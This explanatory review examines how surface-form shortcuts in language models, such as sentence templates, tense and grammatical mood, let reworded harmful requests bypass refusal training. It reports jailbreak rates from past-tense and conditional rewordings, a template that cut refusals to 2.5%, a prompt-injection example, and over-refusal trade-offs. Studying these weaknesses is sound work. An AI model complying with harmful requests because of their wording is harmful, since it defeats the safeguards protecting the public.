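# How surface shortcuts in language models become security weaknesses

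## What a surface shortcut is and when an attacker can use it

A surface shortcut is a rule that a language model uses to judge a text by its form when it should judge it by its meaning. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from examples. If the examples happen to pair a certain wording with a certain right answer, the model may learn to rely on the wording. Usually nobody notices, because the wording and the right answer keep appearing together. The shortcut becomes a security weakness because an attacker can write a text whose wording leads the model to a wrong answer.

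A *surface feature* is a property of a text's form, such as its grammar, format, vocabulary or tone, that can change while the meaning stays the same. "Close the window" and "Could you close the window?" differ in surface features but make the same request. A *spurious correlation* is a link in the training data between a surface feature and the correct output, where the feature is not what makes the output correct. Suppose a company trains a model to sort customer emails, and nearly every urgent email in its archive is in capital letters. Capitals predict urgency in the archive, but they don't make an email urgent. A model that sorts by capitals has learned a *shortcut*, which is a decision rule that comes from a spurious correlation and relies on a surface feature. The model will do well on the archive but miss urgent emails written with normal capitalization, such as a customer's report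 of a gas leak.

Chat models are trained in two phases. In pretraining, they learn to predict text from a very large collection. *Post-training* is everything after that, and it teaches them to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. A *refusal* is when a model declines a request, such as one for help forging a prescription. The model learns from examples when to refuse, so it can rely on a shortcut to decide, just as the email sorter does.

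A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent, as when the forger rewords the request until the chatbot helps. In a *prompt injection*, the hostile text is in a web page, a file or a tool result, and the model wrongly follows it as an instruction. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarize a page that contains an instruction to forward the user's mail, and the assistant forwards the mail. Developers can also add a *guard model*, a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless and, like the chatbot, learns from examples.

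### How researchers caught models reading the form

The early evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, the classifier should have done no better than guessing, but it labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly. Always choosing the most common label gives about 35%.

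The result came from the workers' habits. When asked for a contradiction, many of them used "nobody", "no" or "never". "Sleeping" also became a sign of contradiction because it clashes with almost any activity, as did "cat", probably because so many of the premises described pictures of dogs. Gururangan and colleagues then tested three strong inference models, scoring them separately on the items the premise-blind classifier had got right (easy) and wrong (hard). On SNLI, the best of the three scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, so it had learned some real inference, but its overall 86.5% overstated how much. Such data is hard to clean because no single example in it is wrong, and deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels.

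McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied shortcuts based on sentence structure rather than single words. They suspected that models used three rules of thumb about syntax, and built a test called HANS in which the rules give the right answer for half of the 30,000 sentence pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The table gives each rule, a pair for which it fails, and the number of MultiNLI training pairs that support and contradict it. It also gives the accuracy of BERT, then a state-of-the-art language model, on pairs where the rule fails.

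| Rule of thumb | The premise entails... | Pair that breaks it | Training pairs for / against | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 / 261 | 16% |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 / 72 | 4% |
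| Constituent | any complete phrase inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 / 58 | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, it scored 95% or more on pairs where the rule of thumb gives the right answer, and far below chance on pairs where the rule fails. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, but their accuracy was about the same on both halves (75% and 77%), so they were not using these rules. The 261 counterexamples in the training data were also weaker than their number suggests, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a model can fit those by learning another shortcut about negation.

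BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed. Earlier work had shown it doing well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object, yet it scored 0% on pairs that swap the two. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the training data did not show how that information bears on inference. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, about 8% of the size of the original training set, BERT became close to perfect on HANS. When they left some sentence types out of the added pairs, BERT improved on only some of those types. If the passive premises it trained on never entailed the hypothesis, BERT got every pair wrong where one did, likely because it had learned to answer "no" whenever the premise was passive.

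*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a single account of shortcuts in vision, language and game-playing. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails when the data change. This distinguishes shortcuts from rules that fit only the training data and from rules that still work after the change. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them does well on typical photographs but fails on a cow on a beach. A pneumonia detector did well on scans from the hospitals it had trained on and poorly on scans from elsewhere, because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The usual benchmark is a random slice of the same data, so it cannot separate a shortcut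 from the rule the designers intended. The paper also links shortcuts to security, arguing that when an attacker can flip a prediction without changing the content, the model is probably relying on something like a shortcut.

The models in this history are small by current standards, but the pattern persists in later models. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) found that its fine-tuned baseline models still answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS, although that is the correct answer for only half the items. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports the same shortcut pattern in all eight large language models it tested, on inference items they had not seen. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) traced both wrong answers and bypassed refusals in post-trained chat models to the same kind of fault.

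### Meaning, form and an invented rule that is right 97.5% of the time

For refusals, *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) splits a prompt X into two parts, X = (C, S). C is the meaning, in particular whether the user intends harm. S is the set of surface features that correlate with refusal in the training data but don't determine whether the request is harmful. Liu and colleagues have formatting and alarming words in mind, but S could also include grammar and tone. A safe model should decide whether to refuse based on C alone.

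The split between form and meaning is an idealisation, because word order is part of form but can change the meaning. For example, "the judge paid the actor" and "the actor paid the judge" describe different events. A change therefore counts as a change of S only if a competent reader would take the two versions to mean the same thing.

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse harmful requests and trains it on 100 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. Of the harmful requests, 95 are commands and 5 are questions. The model instead learns to refuse a request only if it is both harmful and phrased as a command. That rule handles all the harmless requests and 95 of the harmful ones correctly, for an accuracy of 97.5%. The model would score about the same on a new test set with the same mix, and most developers would be pleased with that score.

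Let q be the share of harmful requests that arrive as questions. The rule refuses a share 1 − q of the harmful requests, and its accuracy on an even mix of harmful and harmless requests is 1 − q/2. In the training data q was 0.05. An attacker can raise it to 1 by phrasing every harmful request as a question, without changing the model or what any request means. The model then refuses none of the harmful requests, and its accuracy drops to 50% because it is right only on the harmless ones.

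### Why training settles for the easier feature

*Simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to settle on the easier feature, is the usual explanation for why training would stop at 97.5% when a perfect rule is available. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to make the best possible use of it. One of the paper's experiments, which resembles the invented case, used artificial data with one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and many complicated features that each predicted it perfectly. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data. When the experimenters scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, so the networks had relied on that feature completely. When the experimenters removed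 it before training, the same networks learned the complicated features from the same amount of data and scored 100%, which shows that they had the capacity to do so. These were small networks trained on synthetic data, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect extends further.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network learns it, and finds that a network can favor an easier feature over a more predictive one. Language has many easy features. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that a model can often predict a piece of text from a familiar phrase, a stylistic cue or a syntactic template (a recurring sequence of parts of speech). Learning one of these lowers the model's training error, even if it has learned nothing deeper. Liu and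 colleagues describe a related mechanism, gradient starvation, in which an easy feature uses up the training signal before the model has learned a harder one.

The length of a rule's English description is a poor guide to how easily a network learns it. The invented rule, "refuse if harmful and phrased as a command", is longer than "refuse if harmful" but may be easier to learn. A model trained on 95 harmful commands can do well by recognising harm as it appears in commands. Recognising it in questions too may take extra learning, and only five examples reward that.

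Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this trade-off into a formula. They model training as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

total cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example due to the rule's poor predictions. A harder rule has the lower total only when N times its reduction in D exceeds its extra L. In the refusal example, suppose that the shortcut needs 4 extra bits for each of the five harmful questions and that the full rule takes 60 more bits to describe. With 200 examples, the shortcut's poor predictions add 20 bits, but its description is 60 bits shorter, so it has the lower total. The full rule has the lower total once the developer has more than 600 examples with the same mix, or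 more than 15 harmful questions among the original 200.

On this account, more data can cure a shortcut, but only if they include exceptions to it. This helps explain why Geirhos and colleagues still found very large datasets full of shortcuts. If all 100 harmful requests had been commands, both rules would have predicted the training set equally well, and no value of N would have favoured the right one. Marty and colleagues also find that, past a certain point, more data lead the learner to complex cues that hold only in the places the data came from. They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, so applying it to language models is an extrapolation.

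### From shortcut to security weakness

Plenty of shortcuts are harmless to everyone except the developer's pride. Write the model's decision as f(C, S). The invented example became an attack because three things were true at once:

1. The decision depends on S: for some fixed meaning C, changing the form changes f(C, S).
2. The attacker can set S cheaply.
3. The attacker's goal survives the change, so that the new version still gets them what they wanted.

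The attack fails if any one of these conditions is missing. If the model had also learned to refuse harmful questions, rewording the command as a question would gain the attacker nothing. How easily an attacker can change a feature depends on who controls it. Anyone can turn a command into a question, but a user of a hosted chatbot normally cannot change the markers that the provider's server puts around each message, while someone running a downloaded copy can. The condition most easily forgotten is that the change must preserve the attacker's goal. A spammer can evade a filter that blocks every email with a link by leaving out the link, but the email is then useless if the spammer needs the click. Likewise, garbling a harmful request until the model accepts it is of little use if the answer is garbled too. In the invented example, rewording the command as a question preserves the goal because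 the answer contains the same information.

A shortcut can cause three kinds of error, which need to be measured separately. The model may give a *wrong answer*, as BERT did when subject and object changed places. This can happen without anyone intending it, and often nobody benefits. The model may also *let a harmful request through*, which is what a jailbreaker wants, or *block a harmless request*, which is called over-refusal. Suppose the invented model had learned the cruder rule of refusing every command, and half of the harmless requests were commands. It would refuse 50 harmless requests and still answer the five harmful questions, handling 145 of the 200 requests correctly. Over-refusal usually hurts ordinary users, but it can help an attacker who can write part of the text that someone else's system must process. A model that refuses everything lets no harmful request through, so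 a low rate of successful attacks means little without the rate at which the same model refuses harmless requests.

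## Answers set off by familiar sentence patterns

People tend to ask about a given subject in the same few ways. For example, they often ask which country a city is in with a question like "Where is Paris located?" A language model that has seen many such questions may learn to associate this sentence pattern with country names, and then answer from the pattern without using the rest of the question. Shaib and colleagues tried to measure how much models do this, first by looking at wrong answers and then at refusals.

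A syntactic template describes a sentence's pattern as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. Each prompt also has a *domain*, the subject area or task it belongs to, such as geography or cookery. A training example has three parts: a domain d, a template t and the entities e it is about, here Paris and France.

A template τ is *spuriously predictive* in a domain when it is much more frequent there than in the data as a whole:

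P(τ | d) ≫ P(τ)

Suppose a training set has 10,000 prompts, of which 500 are about geography. The "Where is Paris located?" template appears in 400 of the geography prompts and 100 of the others, which is 80% of geography prompts and 5% of all prompts. A model that guesses geography whenever the template appears will be right four times out of five. Shaib and colleagues set no threshold for how much higher the first percentage must be than the second. The definition also describes only the data, so it takes an experiment to find out whether a model relies on the template.

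### Five versions of one question

The experiments compare a model's answers to five versions of the same prompt.

| Version | What it does | Example | Sensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | uses the wording of the training data | "Where is Paris located?" | France |
| Synonym | changes words, keeps template and meaning | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | France |
| Antonym | keeps the template, reverses key words | "Where is Paris undefined?" | none |
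| Disfluent | keeps the template, fills it with random words | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | none |
| Paraphrase | keeps the meaning, changes the template | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | France |

Shaib and colleagues report that a model answered "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The question is meaningless, so the model may have relied on its sentence template, or on the word "Paris", which often appears with "France". To tell these explanations apart, the researchers keep the entities and borrow a template from another domain. The model should still answer "France" if it relied on the word "Paris", but start to fail if it relied on the template. They call a prompt *in-domain* if it uses a template from the entities' own domain and *cross-domain* if it uses a borrowed one.

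Their measure of reliance, which they call risk, is

R(d) = E₍p,t,e₎ [ E M(e | p⁻) + E M(e | p⁺) ]

Here p is a prompt from domain d, and E stands for an average. M(e | p⁺) is the probability that the model gives the right entity when the prompt keeps its meaning (exact or synonym), and M(e | p⁻) is the same probability when the meaning is broken (antonym or disfluent). The formula averages each over the possible rewordings, adds the two, and averages the sum over the prompts in the domain. The formula excludes paraphrases.

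R runs from 0 to 2, and a high value is not bad in itself. A model that understands every prompt gives the right entity when the prompt makes sense and not otherwise, so its R is 1 with either template. A model that has memorised "Paris goes with France" has an R of 2 with either template. A model that answers purely by template has an R of 2 in-domain and 0 cross-domain. Shaib and colleagues therefore say that a model relies on templates only if it does well on meaning-preserving prompts and its R drops sharply when the template comes from another domain.

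A model that reacts to particular words could also meet both conditions. If "located" and its synonyms set off the answer, R would be 1 in-domain and 0 cross-domain. Shaib and colleagues therefore also check each version separately. If the words are the trigger, in-domain accuracy should be high on exact and synonym prompts and low on antonym and disfluent ones. If the grammar is the trigger, accuracy should be high on all four, because they share the same template.

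### Training a model on one sentence pattern per subject

For a controlled test, Shaib and colleagues used facts from T-REx, a database built from Wikipedia, to write a training set of 21,606 examples. The facts covered 17 relations, such as a place's country, a person's occupation or a book's author. Each relation got a single template, which they deliberately worded vaguely because a phrase such as "is located in" would have revealed the subject. Every fact about a country, for example, took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They then fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and had the models complete sentences. The table gives the accuracy of the versions that had already gone through post-training.

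| Model | Template | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | own | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B | borrowed | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B | own | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B | borrowed | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B | own | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13B | borrowed | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

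On exact, synonym and antonym prompts, the models scored 0.90 to 0.94 when the template matched the domain, and 0.37 to 0.54 lower when the template came from another domain. Larger size didn't help, as the 13B model had the largest drop on exact prompts, although it did better than the smaller models on paraphrases when the template matched the domain. Post-training didn't help either, as the base models, which had only gone through pretraining, lost 0.45 to 0.57.

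The prompts in the disfluent column have exactly the right sequence of parts of speech, but with filler like "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under". If the sequence alone set off the answer, accuracy should have been near 0.9. It was 0.13 to 0.24, slightly worse than with a borrowed template. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore a striking but unusual example. Models in the controlled experiment answered these prompts correctly about one time in five, although Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, said that models often answered correctly "even when the question was complete nonsense".

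The high antonym scores are weaker evidence that the models ignored meaning than they seem, because the antonym prompt for countries doesn't reverse the original meaning. It reads "X is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with Y". "Lack" and "detachment" cancel out, so a patient reader would conclude that X and Y are connected, as in the original sentence.

A deeper problem with the bland wording is that the templates indicate only that two things are associated, not which association the experimenters want. The United Kingdom, for example, is associated with London, England and the pound. One item paired it with London, and the model answered correctly when given the right template but wrote "England" when given the template for countries. Likewise, when Catalonia appeared in the template used in training for what kind of thing something is, the model wrote "province"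 where the answer key had "Spain". These answers are reasonable if the template is a code for the type of fact, and in this training set it was, with no other clue available to the models.

The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to associate a sentence pattern with a type of answer, and that this association can lead it to a wrong answer. It doesn't show that the model would prefer the pattern when the meaning also points to the answer. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a test of preference between a different pair of features. The experimenters fine-tuned a language model to tell code from prose, using data in which all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English, so the model could use either clue. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted by language. An equivalent test for grammar would be to train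 a model on sentences that say "is located in" outright, always in the same template, and then put the phrase in another relation's template.

### Models that had never seen the artificial data

Shaib and colleagues also tested models as their developers had released them, because a shortcut planted by experimenters is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces one. They used FlanV2, a public collection of training prompts made by putting examples from many datasets into a fixed set of templates, which OLMo-2-7B had been trained on. Each of four tasks served as a domain: judging the sentiment of a tweet (Sentiment140), deciding whether one sentence entails another (E-SNLI), summarising a news story (Newsroom) and doing a common-sense reasoning exercise (Sensemaking). The table gives accuracy on synonym prompts, first in-domain and then cross-domain.

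| Model | Sentiment140 | E-SNLI | Newsroom | Sensemaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.53 → 0.36 | 0.33 → 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.30 | 0.78 → 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.81 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 | – | – |

Every model except Llama-4-Maverick did much worse cross-domain, but the models may again have been reacting to the words rather than the grammar. On Sentiment140, OLMo-2's in-domain accuracy fell from 0.85 with synonyms to 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words. On E-SNLI it fell from 0.61 to 0.35 and 0.33, about what guessing among three labels would give, and the Newsroom results are similar. Under the experimenters' own guide, this pattern indicates a model that reacts to words. The Sensemaking results are closer to the pattern for grammar,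 since accuracy was slightly higher with random words than with synonyms (0.42 against 0.33), but those scores are too low to meet the condition that the model does well in-domain.

Some results fit no profile. For example, GPT-4o scored 0.89 on E-SNLI with random words in the instructions and 0.44 with sensible synonyms. The scoring method could partly explain this. Shaib and colleagues searched each output for the correct label, so a rambling answer that mentioned every label might have been marked correct.

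In a few of the printed answers, GPT-4o-mini ignores an important word. Asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", with the options positive, negative and neutral, it replied that the attitude was positive, which would be correct if the question did not include "not". A helpful person might also answer this way, because the question is odd enough to look like a typing mistake.

### Does the test create its own gap?

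Shaib and colleagues assigned templates to domains in advance for the controlled experiment, but for the released models they based the assignment on each model's answers. In their example, a model that has seen five templates in training is asked about Paris with each. If it answers correctly with templates 1, 2 and 4, those count as in-domain for Paris, and templates 3 and 5 count as cross-domain. They then compare the model's performance on the synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase versions of the two groups.

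This looks circular. The cross-domain group consists of prompts that the model has just got wrong, and a model will often get a slightly reworded version of such a prompt wrong too, whatever the reason for the first error. For example, the template may be badly phrased or may bury the question under a long preamble.

A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model classifies tweets using two templates, a clear one with which it is right 90% of the time and a confusing one with which it is right 50% of the time. Its mistakes are random, swapping in synonyms leaves both rates unchanged, and it has learned no link at all between templates and domains. Out of 100 tweets:

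- It gets 45 right with both templates, and the procedure discards them because they have no cross-domain counterpart.
- It gets 45 right with the clear template only, 5 with the confusing template only, and 5 with neither.

The in-domain group then has 50 prompts, 45 of which use the clear template. The cross-domain group has 60, 50 of which use the confusing template. On the synonym versions, the model should score 86% on the in-domain group and 57% on the cross-domain group. A model without the shortcut would therefore show a 29-point gap, compared with the measured gaps on Sentiment140 of 33 points for GPT-4o and 37 for OLMo-2. The gap widens if some tweets are also harder to judge with one template than with the other.

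The objection doesn't prove that the measured gaps are artefacts, since a template might be hard for a model because training tied it to some other task. The procedure also doesn't always yield a gap. Llama-4-Maverick, for example, scored 0.84 and 0.81 on E-SNLI. (Shaib and colleagues take that flat result as a sign of memorised examples, though a model that had memorised them should not have dropped to 0.53 on antonyms.) When there is a gap, it does show that failures with a template tend to persist when the words change. To trace these failures to training, one could run the same prompts through OLMo-2 before and after it trains on FlanV2, or sort the templates by their source dataset, regardless of whether the model succeeded on them.

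The causal claim is even weaker for the closed models, because nobody outside the companies knows whether they trained on FlanV2. Shaib and colleagues therefore call their results on GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. The samples also seem to have been tiny. The results table doesn't give sample sizes, but Llama-4-Maverick's four in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are 0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.50, all multiples of one sixth, and the GPT models' scores on that task fit groups of 8 to 16 prompts. If those group sizes are right, GPT-4o's fall from 0.69 to 0.36 is a change from 11 right out of 16 to 5 out of 14, which could easily be due to chance.

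### A template that lowered refusals from 40% to 2.5%

A link between template and domain matters more for security if some domains contain refusals and others don't. OLMo-2's post-training data include WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. The model must learn to refuse many of these requests. One opening phrase occurs 87 times in the collection. The data also include step-by-step reasoning exercises, which contain no refusals and have their own templates, one of which occurs 54 times. A model could learn from this data to answer anything that looks like a reasoning exercise.

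Shaib and colleagues first tried the idea on a request for advice on how to "bomb an interview", meaning to do badly in one. The model learns from its training data to refuse this request. OLMo-2-7B refused when the request came with a reworded version of its usual opening, but answered when it came with the reasoning template. GPT-4o-mini answered too. This is weak evidence of danger, because the request is harmless and refusing it was arguably the mistake.

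The larger test, also on OLMo-2-7B, used 1,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak. The experimenters added a template before or after each request and counted refusals. Without a template, the model refused 40% of the requests.

| Version of the template | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
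| Antonym | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Paraphrase | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |
| Disfluent | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |

The fall to 2.5% is very large, and an attacker wouldn't care what caused it, but grammar is an unlikely cause. The synonym version has the same grammar as the exact version and much the same meaning, yet it only brought refusals down to 35.7%. Random words in the same grammatical slots lowered them further, to 21.5%. The synonym version also sets the same reasoning exercise, and the model went on refusing, which counts against the idea that the exercise keeps the model from recognizing a harmful request. That leaves the wording itself, which appeared many times in OLMo-2's training and never next to a refusal. This would still be a surface shortcut, but one that depends on a stock phrase rather than on grammar.

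The maths columns are harder to reconcile with the theory. Maths problems presumably come without refusals too, so a maths template should have made the model more compliant, but it made the model refuse *more* in eight of the ten cases. The paper's summary row, which is supposed to give the largest change in each column, is misleading. It shows downward arrows for maths of 8.2 points (template before the request) and 25.3 points (template after), but both changes are increases, from 39.9% to 48.1% and from 39.9% to 65.2%. The largest changes are a fall of 21 points for the antonym version placed before the request and a rise of 38.6 points for the paraphrase placed after it. The accompanying text says that maths templates still reduce refusals, only less severely, which is true in only two of the ten cases.

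A model can also fail to refuse a harmful request without giving useful help with a crime. Shaib and colleagues counted refusals but did not score how harmful or useful the other answers were. They acknowledge the "jailbreak tax", the loss of quality that can come with getting round a model's refusals. Their appendix prints several answers that go along with harmful requests, but one, about dangerous household chemicals, is mostly a list of things to keep apart. The study shows that two of the three conditions for an attack are met, since the decision to refuse depends on the form of the request and the user can easily change that form. The evidence on the third, whether the attacker's goal survives, is limited to a handful of examples. OLMo-2-7B was also weakly protected to begin with, as 60% of harmful requests already got past it.

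A cleaner test of grammar would leave out the extra text and change the sentence form of the request itself, as *Mood Matters* (2026) does.

### Rewording studies by other groups

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, but several groups have measured how rewording changes a model's answers, and they mostly found much smaller effects than the controlled experiment did. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on reworded questions from ARC, a set of school science questions. Accuracy fell by 0.06 to 0.10, though some rewordings turned wrong answers into right ones. In *SCHEDBench* (2026), where models had to draw up schedules under a list of constraints, rewording the problem changed the rate of violations by a median of 0.031. For most models, the change was close to the variation between random seeds.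 Only Llama-4-Maverick, whose E-SNLI scores had barely moved between templates, clearly exceeded that variation.

The drops of 0.37 to 0.54 are therefore best interpreted as the effect of giving every domain exactly one sentence pattern. Ordinary training data are more mixed. As a remedy, Shaib and colleagues propose varying the sentence patterns within each domain even more, but they have not tested this.

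A model can be sensitive to wording without linking a sentence pattern to a subject. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models grading other models' output gave verdicts that agreed poorly when the grading instructions were reworded. The researchers sorted the rewordings by six kinds of surface change, such as the syntax of the instruction or the role it assigned to the judge. No kind consistently produced better agreement, so the results showed no pattern that an attacker could learn and reuse. Some of the disagreement may have been legitimate, because human annotators rated the rewordings at 76 out of 100 for equivalence.

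The closest support comes from mathematics. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) reports that models often fail on questions with an unfamiliar sentence structure even though they can solve the same problems in a more standard form, and that restructuring the sentences helps even strong models. The researchers attribute the failures to sentence structure cueing the wrong solution method, which is similar to a template cueing the wrong domain. But simpler sentences are easier to follow anyway, which could also explain the improvement.

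Some benchmark designers already guard against this problem. *CausalFlip* (2026), a test of causal judgment, uses questions designed so that a model relying on topic alone would get them wrong. The paper found that models might still be picking up on recurring phrases, so it added a second format, in which the model judges a statement instead of answering a question, to make the phrasing less of a clue to the answer.

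The largest gap in the evidence is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Shaib and colleagues did not test any, and the models they did test date from 2024 and early 2025. Working through a question could plausibly help, because a model that restates the question in its own words replaces the original template, but evidence from a different shortcut suggests that the help may be partial. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) gave models 140 groups of physics problems containing misleading numbers. The numbers swayed Qwen2.5-7B on 50% of the groups, Llama-3.1-8B on 22.9%, and a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning on 27.1%. The researchers could not confirm how their measurement lined up with the DeepSeek model's written reasoning, so the 27.1% may not reflect the answers that model would have settled on.

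## Refusals that depend on the grammar of the request

Rewording a harmful request in the past tense can get it past a chat model's refusal training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests from JBB-Behaviors, a public test set, into questions about the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted a success if at least one answer was harmful. The table gives the *attack success rate*, the share of requests that got a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4.

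| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

Part of the rise comes from the 20 tries, but a single past-tense rewording already worked on GPT-4o for 57% of the requests. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's past-tense rate was 65% instead of 88%. The future-tense results are harder to interpret because the paper's appendix repeats the past-tense rewriting instructions where the future-tense ones should be.

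OpenAI's o1-preview is the only reasoning model in the table. The summaries of its reasoning often described a past-tense request as potentially harmful, but the model still answered it as a historical question. Many of its answers were too general to help an attacker much.

Treating a past-tense question as history may be reasonable. "How did people forge prescriptions?" could come from a historian of medicine, and a competent reader might infer a different intent from it than from a command to forge one. Tense is therefore a borderline case of a surface feature. An attacker can still exploit it, because an account of how people did something often explains how to do it.

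Andriushchenko and Flammarion think refusal training doesn't generalize to past-tense requests because they differ too much from the refusal examples in the training data. They further trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse half of the past-tense requests and tested it on the other half. The attack success rate on those fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the added data, and to zero when they made up 5%. But at 5%, the model also refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%.

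### One request in eight grammatical forms

The past-tense rewording turns a command into a question and also shifts it from the present to the past. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues tested these changes separately, along with several others. They used the same 100 harmful requests, all originally commands, and 100 harmless requests that sound harmful. They had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite each request in seven other grammatical forms and checked samples of each form by hand.

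They then tested 16 open chat models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every request ten times, and WildGuard, a guard model, labelled the answers. They measured ASR@10, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the ten answers was both compliant and harmful.

The conditional form ("If someone wanted to...") had the highest ASR@10 in all 16 models. Its rate exceeded the command form's by between 15 points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). Larger models were not reliably protected, as the larger model had the bigger rise in three of the eight families. WildGuard probably did not exaggerate the rates. The researchers labelled 120 answers themselves and disagreed with it on ten, nine of which it had labelled as refusals and they had labelled as compliance.

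The researchers also tested Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model whose internals they later examined, on both sets of requests in each form. The table shows how many requests out of 100 the model refused, with one answer per request. The example sentences are invented and harmless.

| Form | Example | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | "Explain how to prune a rose." | 100 | 25 | 75 |
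| Statement | "I would like to know how to prune a rose." | 98 | 30 | 68 |
| Passive question | "How are roses pruned?" | 90 | 8 | 82 |
| Present question | "How do people prune roses?" | 89 | 16 | 73 |
| Future question | "How will people prune roses?" | 88 | 16 | 72 |
| Past question | "How did people prune roses?" | 83 | 17 | 66 |
| Nominalised | "An explanation of the pruning of roses." | 79 | 13 | 66 |
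| Conditional | "If someone wanted to prune a rose, how would they do it?" | 76 | 8 | 68 |

On this model, most of the past-tense effect comes from phrasing the request as a question. Turning the command into a present-tense question reduces the number of refusals by 11, and putting that question in the past tense reduces it by another 6.

The model also refused 98 of the harmful statements, so a simple rule about commands doesn't explain its refusals. Klerings and colleagues, discussing a different experiment, suggest that commands and statements may both express harmful intent more explicitly than the other forms do. If so, the model may be responding partly to how openly the speaker asks for something, which is closer to meaning than grammar is.

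In every form, the model refused far more of the harmful requests than of the harmless ones. The difference, which appears in the last column but not in the success rates, stayed between 66 and 82 points. The conditional form made the model answer more of both kinds of request, but did not greatly reduce its ability to tell them apart.

### One success in ten and the worst of seven forms

Two choices raise the headline figures. One is to count a request if any of ten tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

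1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

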